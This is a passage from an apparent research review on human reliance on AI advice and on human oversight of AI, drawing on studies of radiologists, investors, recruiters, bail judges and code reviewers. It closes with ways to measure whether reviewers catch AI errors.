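That gap is an estimate of harm, and only indirectly of reliance. The trial had no group without AI, so the gap includes both physicians misled into a wrong answer and physicians who would have been wrong alone and lost the help of a correct model. Only the misled physicians relied too much. Still, the physicians were trained and free to ignore the model, and they did much worse when it was wrong.

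Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured more directly how often doctors followed wrong advice. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with images and left GPT-4's errors as they were. Some radiologists worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis by itself, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

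| What the model gave | Model right | Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis | Gain in accuracy over working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 25–31% | 5 points, not significant |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (the top one) | 63–80% | 2.5 points, not significant |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | 12 points |

The ranges arise because the model sometimes gave a correct explanation along with a wrong diagnosis. In the 2026 study that tested physicians before and after they saw a language model's answer, physicians followed wrong advice about 35 percent of the time, which is close to the rates for two of the three formats in Spitzer and colleagues' study. The agreement is encouraging, but the two studies measure reliance differently. Spitzer and colleagues count any match between the radiologist's diagnosis and the model's, so their figure includes radiologists who would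 have made the same mistake without the AI.

The difference between formats is also less certain than it appears in the table. The model was wrong on five cases with a single diagnosis, seven with the ranked list, and four with step-by-step reasoning, so radiologists in the three groups faced different mistakes, some perhaps more believable than others. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which the model was consistently right or consistently wrong, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this restriction also removes the cases where the model's help made the most difference.

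Another study, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), casts doubt on the idea that seeing a model's reasoning protects doctors from bad advice. Physicians answered questions about rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer, and then saw its reasoning. When the model's response was biased, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning didn't help. The odds ratio for this effect is 46, with a confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so its size is essentially unknown. The outcome also combines unchanged answers with worse ones, although an unchanged answer may mean that the physician resisted the bad advice. Physicians tended to rate the biased responses as neutral or poor, so many of them seem to have noticed that something was wrong.

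According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026), most randomized evidence on language models comes from written cases or structured tasks. In that study, doctors instead received AI suggestions while they were still questioning a patient, which is closer to the pace of a real consultation. The consultations were simulated, so nobody's health depended on the outcome.

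### With a patient at risk

Trials in live practice involve real patients, but most measure patient outcomes, not how doctors used the advice. In Sweden's MASAI trial, about 80,000 women had mammograms read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with an AI that determined whether one or two radiologists should look. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the other, and the AI group required 44 percent fewer readings. They may have found the extra cancers by following the AI's marks or by concentrating on the riskier images. The totals are consistent with both explanations and don't measure how often radiologists accepted a wrong mark.

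Germany's PRAIM study of breast screening came closer to measuring reliance because it followed the judge-advisor procedure with real patients. When a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert and the radiologist could reconsider. The alert appeared for about 4,000 women. Radiologists changed their minds a little over a quarter of the time, and doctors later diagnosed about 200 cancers among these women.

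Rejecting nearly three quarters of the alerts is not necessarily severe underreliance, because cancer is rare in screening and most alerts are false. Suppose an AI flags 90 percent of women with cancer and 5 percent of healthy women. If six women in a thousand have cancer, about one alert in ten is correct. In a test set where half of the women have cancer, about 19 alerts in 20 are correct. A radiologist who accepts every alert would therefore do very well in the study, but in the clinic would call back about nine healthy women for every woman with cancer.

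In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had radiologists read mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half of them from women with cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. The set included the assessments radiologists had made when the women came for screening, so the study readings can be compared with a reading of the same images made when a woman's health depended on it. But the share of cancers also changed, and probably the readers did too, so a difference between the readings couldn't be attributed to the stakes.

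Agarwal and colleagues made a similar comparison for chest X-rays. On the two main conditions, the experiment's radiologists, working without AI, and the radiologists who originally diagnosed the patients both disagreed with the specialists on 19.4 percent of judgments. The margin of error is about three percentage points either way. For a wider set of conditions, the match depends on how the researchers count uncertain original reports. Counting them as negative gives error rates of 6.5 percent for the original radiologists and 8.6 percent for the experiment's radiologists, while counting them as positive removes the difference.

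This is the best available evidence that radiologists put normal effort into an experiment when they are paid by the piece. But it concerns reading X-rays without AI. A radiologist might examine an X-ray with the usual care when alone and still rely more on an AI when no patient can be harmed.

No published study appears to have had the same clinicians judge the same cases with the same AI advice, once with a patient at risk and once without. Researchers can't expose a patient to bad advice just to see what the doctor does, but a hospital could get most of the comparison by adding some old cases to its radiologists' daily worklists, after telling them that it would do this from time to time and getting their consent. The radiologists would read each old case believing that it probably belonged to a waiting patient, then read it again months later, knowing it was part of a study. The AI would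 make its own mistakes on the old cases, so nobody would have to plant any, and the hospital would only need to remove the extra reports before they reached anyone's records.

For now, laboratory and field studies in medicine agree on the direction of reliance, since clinicians in both move towards the AI's advice, but the size of that reliance can't be compared. Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists closed 18 percent of the gap between themselves and the AI over all cases, Spitzer and colleagues' radiologists adopted between a quarter and four fifths of wrong diagnoses, and German radiologists accepted a quarter of alerts that were mostly false. These figures vary far more with the form of the advice and the rarity of the disease than they have varied with pay in any experiment so far.

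The comparison also fails for reasons unrelated to effort. Radiologists in the German study chose whether to use the AI, so those who used it may have trusted it more than their colleagues did. In the Swedish trial, the AI determined how many people read each image, so relying on it was the default regardless of what any individual thought. And when a doctor in practice dismisses an alert, it leaves a record that a lawyer may later ask about, so fear of blame could make doctors defer to the AI more than they would in a study without liability. Real risk to a patient might therefore make a doctor check the AI more carefully but also more reluctant to overrule it.

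### Students buying stock forecasts

An experiment about investing can have real stakes without involving anyone else's health, because participants can lose their own money. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka looked at ten charts, each showing a year's share prices, and forecast the price 30 days later. They stated how much they would pay for advice on each chart, then forecast the same ten prices again. A computer drew the prices of the advice at random, following the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method.

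One group could buy forecasts from a machine-learning algorithm, another could buy the average forecast of 198 financial analysts, and a third could buy the average forecast of other students. A perfect forecast earned 20 points, and each percentage point of error reduced the score by one point. The students did not know how good the advice was.

| Source of advice | Average bid, in points | Highest bid at which buying didn't lose money | Share of the way buyers moved towards the advice | Change in net earnings per question |
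|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.97 | 0 | About 0.8 | −3.1 |
| Analysts | 4.21 | 1.94 | About 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Students | 3.02 | 1.11 | 0.57 | −1.4 |

Students bid the most for the algorithm's forecasts, although these were the worst of the three. The difference between bids for the algorithm and for the analysts was only marginally significant (p = 0.095), so it is safer to conclude that students valued the algorithm at least as highly as the analysts. Students who bought the algorithm's forecasts moved their own about four fifths of the way towards them. Their accuracy improved by 0.07 points, compared with 0.5 points on questions where students bought nothing.

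The weight of 0.8 is much higher than the 0.45 that Logg and colleagues found for free advice from an algorithm. Within each group, Hanaki and colleagues found no link between a student's bid and how far the student moved toward the advice, which counts against the obvious explanation that people who bid more for advice trust it more. People may have less confidence in their own guesses about a share price than about how much a man weighs. Hanaki and colleagues also left out about a tenth of observations, in which students moved away from the advice or past it.

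Overpaying in the first round could have been a reasonable mistake, since students who had never seen the algorithm's record had to guess how good its advice was. But students still overpaid in a second experiment, where they could revise their bids repeatedly and received detailed feedback on the quality of the advice and on what they had gained or lost by buying it. They adjusted their bids mainly according to whether their forecasts had improved, and less according to whether the improvement was worth the price. Removing the impressive details from the descriptions of the algorithm and the analysts didn't significantly lower the bids either.

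The students bore their own losses, as investors do, but the losses were tiny, closer in size to those in Noti and Chen's bail task. A student who bid five points received advice on about half of the questions, because prices ran from 0.1 to 10. Buying five forecasts from the algorithm lost about 15 points, or 92 yen. The researchers paid for only one of the experiment's four parts, chosen at random, so the expected loss was about 23 yen, or 15 US cents. Working out whether the advice was worth its price would have saved a student little more than this.

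Raising the sums would probably reduce some of the overpayment, but it might not improve anyone's forecasts, since many economists think past prices are almost useless for predicting future ones.

### Handing an investment to an algorithm

An investor can hand over the whole decision instead of following advice on each forecast. According to Hanaki and colleagues' summary, Holzmeister and colleagues (2023) found that people preferred to delegate their investments to an algorithm, then to experts whose pay depended on the client's results, and lastly to experts on a fixed fee. People who had decided to delegate would pay a similar price for each of the three.

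This is compatible with the bids in Osaka, because Holzmeister and colleagues asked for a price only from people who wanted to delegate, so those who distrusted the algorithm were already excluded. In Osaka everybody bid, and 6 percent offered nothing for the algorithm's advice, 8 percent nothing for the analysts' and 20 percent nothing for the students'. An experimenter who elicits prices only from willing buyers will underestimate how much people's opinions of the sources differ.

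Germann and Merkle (2023) let young adults tie their own pay to the results of either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and, as a rational investor would, had no strong preference for who produced them. This may have been easy because returns were visible and comparable. Filiz and colleagues' business students also knew the success rates, yet more than a third of them chose the worse adviser when the scenario put a company's survival at risk. Those students were deciding for an imaginary company, whereas Germann and Merkle's participants were investing for themselves. This might explain the difference, but that is a guess because no study has varied only whose money is at stake.

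In other financial experiments, people favoured advice that involved a human. Önkal and colleagues (2009) found that people forecasting share prices gave less weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's than to identical advice labelled as a human expert's. Yang and colleagues (2025) found that customers were more likely to follow advice from a person working with an AI than from an AI alone, particularly for high-risk investments. The Osaka students' high opinion of the algorithm may reflect their age, or the 15 years in which people grew used to predictive software. In Logg and colleagues' research, experienced professionals relied less on an algorithm's advice than laypeople did, so fund managers may not behave as students do, even when the sums are the same.

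### Investors with their own savings

The field evidence concerns people who could lose far more than 92 yen. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2019), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising*, studied customers of an Indian brokerage who could use an automated tool that proposed a better-balanced portfolio. For customers who had held fewer than five stocks, the tool made portfolios more diversified and less volatile, and improved their performance. Customers who had held more than ten stocks barely changed how they diversified but traded more, with no gain in performance on average. The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, some common mistakes, such as chasing stocks that have recently risen.

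People with their own money at risk were therefore willing to act on an algorithm's advice, as in Osaka, and how much they benefited depended on how good their own decisions had been. This matches the cost-benefit model, in which an algorithm helps people most where they do worst on their own. But some investors in the second group acted on advice that did not measurably help them and may have cost them trading fees, which resembles the students' overpayment.

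The field study can't show how much people in general rely on such tools. The customers who adopted the tool had more money invested, traded more, and had earned better returns for the risk they took than those who didn't, so comparing the two groups can't separate the tool's effect from existing differences between them. Random assignment in an experiment avoids this problem, but the participants include many people who would never have looked for the advice, so laboratory and field averages describe different populations.

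Field and laboratory studies also measure different things. Calculating the weight of advice requires a first estimate, but investors have only the portfolio they own, not a first estimate of the ideal one. Researchers can instead count how many of the proposed trades an investor makes. Some services rebalance portfolios automatically, so customers rely on the algorithm by doing nothing, and high reliance may be a sign of inertia. Participants in Osaka, by contrast, had to enter a new forecast for every chart, which made ignoring the advice as easy as following it.

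Fees are also less visible outside the laboratory. The Osaka students saw the price of each forecast beside the question and still overpaid. An investor with 5 million yen in a service that charges half a percent a year pays 25,000 yen a year, typically in small deductions that never appear next to a decision. The larger stake gives that investor more reason to check whether the advice is worth the money, but the small deductions make the fee easier to overlook.

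High stakes can make people want to know whether an algorithm is good, but even an investor who checks will learn slowly. Suppose an automated adviser earns an average of one percentage point a year more than the investor would have earned alone, and this difference has a standard deviation of five points from year to year. After n years, the standard error of the average difference is 5/√n points. For the average to be twice its standard error, √n has to be 10, so the investor would need a hundred years of results to tell the adviser's skill from luck. The students in Osaka got more useful feedback in 90 minutes than this investor would get in a lifetime.

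Laboratory and field studies both show that people are willing to use algorithms for financial decisions, although experiments differ on whether people prefer them to human experts. How much people rely on them outside the laboratory is unknown, because the investors studied chose to use the algorithm themselves, relied on it by default, or gave no first answer to compare with their final one. Liability matters less than in medicine when people invest for themselves, since they answer to nobody else. It matters more when a professional adviser recommends an algorithm's portfolio to a client, but none of these experiments covers that case.

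The gap between experiments and real decisions would be easier to close in finance than in medicine. A broker could offer an automated adviser to a random selection of its customers, show them its record, and note which proposed trades each customer accepted. Beforehand, the same customers could make similar choices for a practice portfolio. This would compare the same people on similar decisions with and without real money at stake, and only the investor would bear the cost of a mistake.

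## Comparing experiments with human oversight of AI

Oversight means that a person approves, corrects or stops what an AI proposes, as when a clerk releases payments an AI has prepared or a programmer reviews code an AI has written. Of all the decisions to which people apply reliance experiments, oversight decisions are the least like a crowd task. An overseer may see hundreds of cases a day, nearly all of them fine, and when a bad one gets through, the loss usually falls on a customer or the employer.

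### When a check pays the person who makes it

The clerk can approve a payment at once or check it first. A check changes the outcome only if the AI has made an error and the clerk finds it, so checking pays the clerk if

(chance of error) × (chance of catching it) × (loss the clerk bears) > cost of checking

Suppose the AI gets one payment in 500 wrong. A check catches 80 percent of errors and takes 30 seconds, which costs about 17p at £20 an hour. If a missed error costs the clerk an average of £5, for example through a 1 percent chance of losing a £500 bonus, the check is worth 0.002 × 0.8 × £5 = 0.8p to them, about a twentieth of what it costs. If the same error costs the employer £50,000, the check is worth £80 to the employer.

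| AI's error rate | Value of a check to a clerk who bears £5 | Value to an employer who bears £50,000 | Loss at which a 17p check pays the clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | £1.00 | £10,000 | 83p |
| 5% | 20p | £2,000 | £4.17 |
| 1% | 4p | £400 | £21 |
| 0.2% | 0.8p | £80 | £104 |

If the AI is wrong a quarter of the time, a crowd worker who earns 6p for each right answer gains an average of 0.25 × 0.8 × 6p = 1.2p from a check, which is more than the clerk gains with £5 at risk. Crowd experiments have lower stakes than most workplaces, but their participants may have more reason to check because the AI's errors are much more common.

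Thirty seconds of checking costs a clerk with an empty queue almost nothing, but it may cost a clerk with a quota more than 17p. The 80 percent catch rate is also generous. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients, and the physicians reviewing them caught only a quarter to a third of the errors. At a 30 percent catch rate, the check is worth 0.3p to the clerk and £30 to the employer, so the two still disagree about whether the clerk should check.

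Checking is usually a matter of degree, since people who look for longer find more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search and measures the effort of checking and repair, and the harm from missed errors, in minutes of work. If an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and 600 to deal with if it gets through, checking is worthwhile only when the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85 percent. Above that rate, a worker who knows the error rate and weighs the effort against the harm lets errors through in 0.85 percent of drafts, whether the AI gets 2 percent or 30 percent of them wrong. A better AI therefore shortens checking but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85 percent, when checking stops.

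The 600 minutes include costs that fall on other people. A worker who bears only £5 of the cost, equal to 15 minutes at £20 an hour, has a threshold of 5 / (15 − 10), or 100 percent. That worker would gain nothing by checking even a draft that was certain to contain an error.

Results also depend on what the reviewer believes about the AI. Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer that compared briefs with company filings, so the result is not direct evidence about people. When Lijo told it that errors in the drafts were one-tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none otherwise.

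In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents similarly said they adjusted their oversight to the stakes, the time they had, and their confidence in the AI. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another started checking again after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. By the calculation above, it is often sensible to check less once an AI has proved reliable, but someone who has stopped checking will seldom find the error that would change their mind.

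### Paying reviewers to catch rare errors

An employer could pay reviewers more for accuracy, but the pay needed to keep them careful grows as the AI improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes this result by Bastani and Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If a reviewer earns a fixed sum for each correct case, extra effort raises their pay only on the cases that the AI gets wrong. To keep the reviewer equally careful, the sum has to rise in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. Reducing that rate from 25 percent to 0.2 percent multiplies the sum by 125.

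Yin and colleagues also consider more elaborate rules, such as spot checks on random cases, bonuses for overall accuracy, and pay for agreeing with other reviewers. These may slow the growth in pay, but the proof shows that no rule based only on accuracy can stop it.

They propose planting errors and paying reviewers for catching them. If the employer plants errors in 5 percent of payments and offers £5 for each one caught, a check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £5 = 20p to the clerk, however rare the AI's own errors are. At 120 payments an hour, the bonuses come to £24 an hour. This is more than the clerk's wage, but far less than the checks are worth to the employer, at £80 each.

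The proof assumes that reviewers know how often the employer plants errors and respond rationally. The planted errors also have to look like the AI's own. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes, which are more realistic than invented ones but harder to get in large numbers. If the clerk misses a planted error, someone has to stop the payment before the money leaves the account.

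There is little evidence so far that a bonus improves checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people who rated AI output were right 67.3 percent of the time without a bonus for accuracy and 68.9 percent with one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among raters who could see the results of an AI's search for evidence, accuracy was 73.3 percent without the bonus and 72.4 percent with it. The bonus seemed to help unassisted raters on the items the model got wrong, which matter most for oversight. But these errors were much more common than the clerk's, so the experiment doesn't test the case where Yin and colleagues expect pay to fail.

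### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether people check an AI's work less when the AI is better. He hired 181 professional recruiters at their usual rates, $40 an hour on average, to screen 44 applications each for a software job that required mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, so he knew who was good at maths. Recruiters could earn up to $20 extra for accuracy.

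He randomly assigned participants to work alone or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. Participants got feedback on the first 12 applications, and the results come from the other 32.

| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Agreed with the AI | | 53% | 74% | 85% |
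| Right | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters using an AI that was 75 percent accurate spent 50 percent more time on each application than those using one that was 85 percent accurate, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Dell'Acqua concludes that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. The evidence for worse decisions is much weaker than the evidence for less attention. The two groups were correct at similar rates (p = 0.52), and the group with the weaker AI did better only on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence (p of about 0.05).

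Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, points out that recruiters with the 85 percent AI would have done 11 points better by accepting all of its recommendations. He also notes that, besides the different percentages, recruiters read that the company was "very pleased" with the candidates one AI had selected and "pleased" with those of the other, which may have affected how closely they looked.

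However, overall accuracy hides a difference in which advice recruiters rejected, and that difference matters for oversight. On a yes-or-no decision, a recruiter who disagrees with the AI is right exactly when the AI is wrong, so the difference can be roughly estimated from the averages in the table.

| Of 100 applications | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations that recruiters accepted | 1 of 25 | 7 of 15 |
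| Right recommendations that recruiters rejected | 23 of 75 | 18 of 85 |

By this estimate, recruiters with the better AI missed about half of its errors, while those with the weaker AI caught nearly all of its errors but overruled a lot of good advice. The catch rate for the weaker AI looks too high for people who were right only 72 percent of the time on their own, and it relies on published averages that were rounded or adjusted. But even if the weaker AI was really right only 70 percent of the time, recruiters would have accepted only about one in eight of its errors. An employer who loses far more from a missed error than from a needless objection might reasonably prefer the recruiters with the weaker AI.

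Even the better AI in this experiment was wrong 75 times as often as the clerk's AI, so the idea that attention would keep falling as errors became rarer is a guess.

### Judges with risk scores

Judges oversee algorithms with a defendant's liberty at stake, but like the fraud analysts, they get one-sided feedback because they never find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. A rule that forbade overrides would therefore improve most judges' decisions but worsen those of the top 10 percent.

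A judge has little way of knowing which group they belong to. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a mathematical model by De Véricourt and Gurkan (2026) in which people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are, partly because they choose which of its decisions to verify.

Elections provide a rare test of how overseers behave when their own stakes rise. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then soon went back to normal. The share of defendants who missed court or were arrested again hardly changed, so the judges were not using the algorithm any better. They probably expected voters to punish them for releasing someone dangerous against the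 algorithm's advice, but not for jailing someone needlessly.

Recommendations can also protect lenient judges. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared similar bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in marginal cases. Albright suggests that judges have less to lose from a mistake when the recommendation is lenient, because it reduces their liability. Both findings fit McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which an error is worse for a person who went against the recommendation.

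Judges may also disagree with an algorithm on purpose. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied risk scores in sentencing. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they systematically departed from the recommendations, which suggests that they had aims besides preventing crime. The scores did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment. In an earlier version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac also reported that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

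Agreement with the algorithm is just as hard to interpret. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they cited risk scores selectively in pretrial hearings, to justify harsh decisions that helped them deal with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. A researcher with only the court records might count such a decision as reliance, although the judge may have decided before looking at the score.

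### Code review under a heavier load

The closest evidence on workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. By the end of the study, about 90 percent of pull requests were labeled as written by AI.

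| | Before the mandate | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| Reviewers, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It looks as though each reviewer had a fixed amount of attention and approved the remaining pull requests without comment. Because there were so many more pull requests, the number with no human comment roughly quadrupled. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

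These figures don't show that reviewers missed more errors, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to add. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, which could mean the code was good, automated reviewers caught the mistakes, or the mistakes hadn't been found yet. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. The company also introduced automated review during the same months, so the workload wasn't the only thing that changed.

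AI-written code changes got about 9 percent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also took about 20 percent longer to get from first review to completion, so reviewers weren't simply approving them without scrutiny.

### What a crowd study can add

Experiments that separately vary the rarity of errors, workload and pay for human reviewers are hard to find. Dell'Acqua tested error rates of zero and of 15 percent or more, but nothing in between. *Human-AI Complementarity* varied whether raters could earn a bonus but kept their workload the same. At the software company, workload grew but was not randomly assigned.

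A crowd study could cheaply vary the error rate, the time allowed and the reward for catching errors. Some participants might review drafts with errors in 20 percent of them, and others in 5 or 1 percent. Half of each group would have 30 seconds per draft and the other half ten seconds, and the reward for catching an error would be either 10p or £2. The study could show whether people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, whether time pressure makes this worse, and whether a larger reward makes up for it. It would show the direction of each effect, and the results would be more credible if they held for several kinds of draft. Researchers could also add a real interview in which reviewers justify their approvals, since overseers usually answer to someone.

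An organization can't learn from a crowd study what share of errors its own reviewers will catch. One difficulty is that errors may be too rare to measure the rate precisely. If 100 participants review 50 cases each and the AI is wrong once in 500 cases, they will see about ten errors in total, and about nine in ten participants will see none. If they catch eight of the ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. Researchers can get a precise figure by making errors common, but then they are measuring the catch rate of people who expect errors.

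### What could show that oversight works

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on a system's output. The article doesn't specify what share of errors they should catch or how to measure it.

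A company can easily document that its reviewers were trained on automation bias, but that is weak evidence that they catch errors. The physicians in Pakistan had learned to check a model's output, and wrong advice still lowered their scores. The rate at which reviewers override the AI is only slightly better evidence. A low rate could mean that the AI is good or that reviewers aren't checking its output, and a company that set a minimum rate might end up with overrides like those of most bail judges.

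Planting errors in the AI's output is a more direct way to measure how well reviewers catch them. If reviewers catch 80 of 100, the true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 71 and 87 percent. The company would also have to count how often reviewers reject correct output, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

Estimating how many errors get past reviewers also requires knowing how often the AI is wrong. Careful audits of a random sample can provide that rate, which reviewers can't supply because they miss some errors. By the rule that Lijo uses, 1,500 audited cases without an error would justify 95 percent confidence that the AI is wrong less than once in 500 cases. Multiplying the AI's error rate by the share of errors that reviewers miss gives the rate of errors that get through. If the AI is wrong once in 500 cases and reviewers catch 80 percent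 of its errors, about 40 errors get through in every 100,000 cases.

If the planted errors are much more common than real ones, reviewers will be more alert than usual and the measured catch rate will be too high. The company could plant them at the AI's own error rate, one case in 500. Planting 100 errors would then take 50,000 cases, about ten weeks' work for one clerk checking 120 payments an hour.
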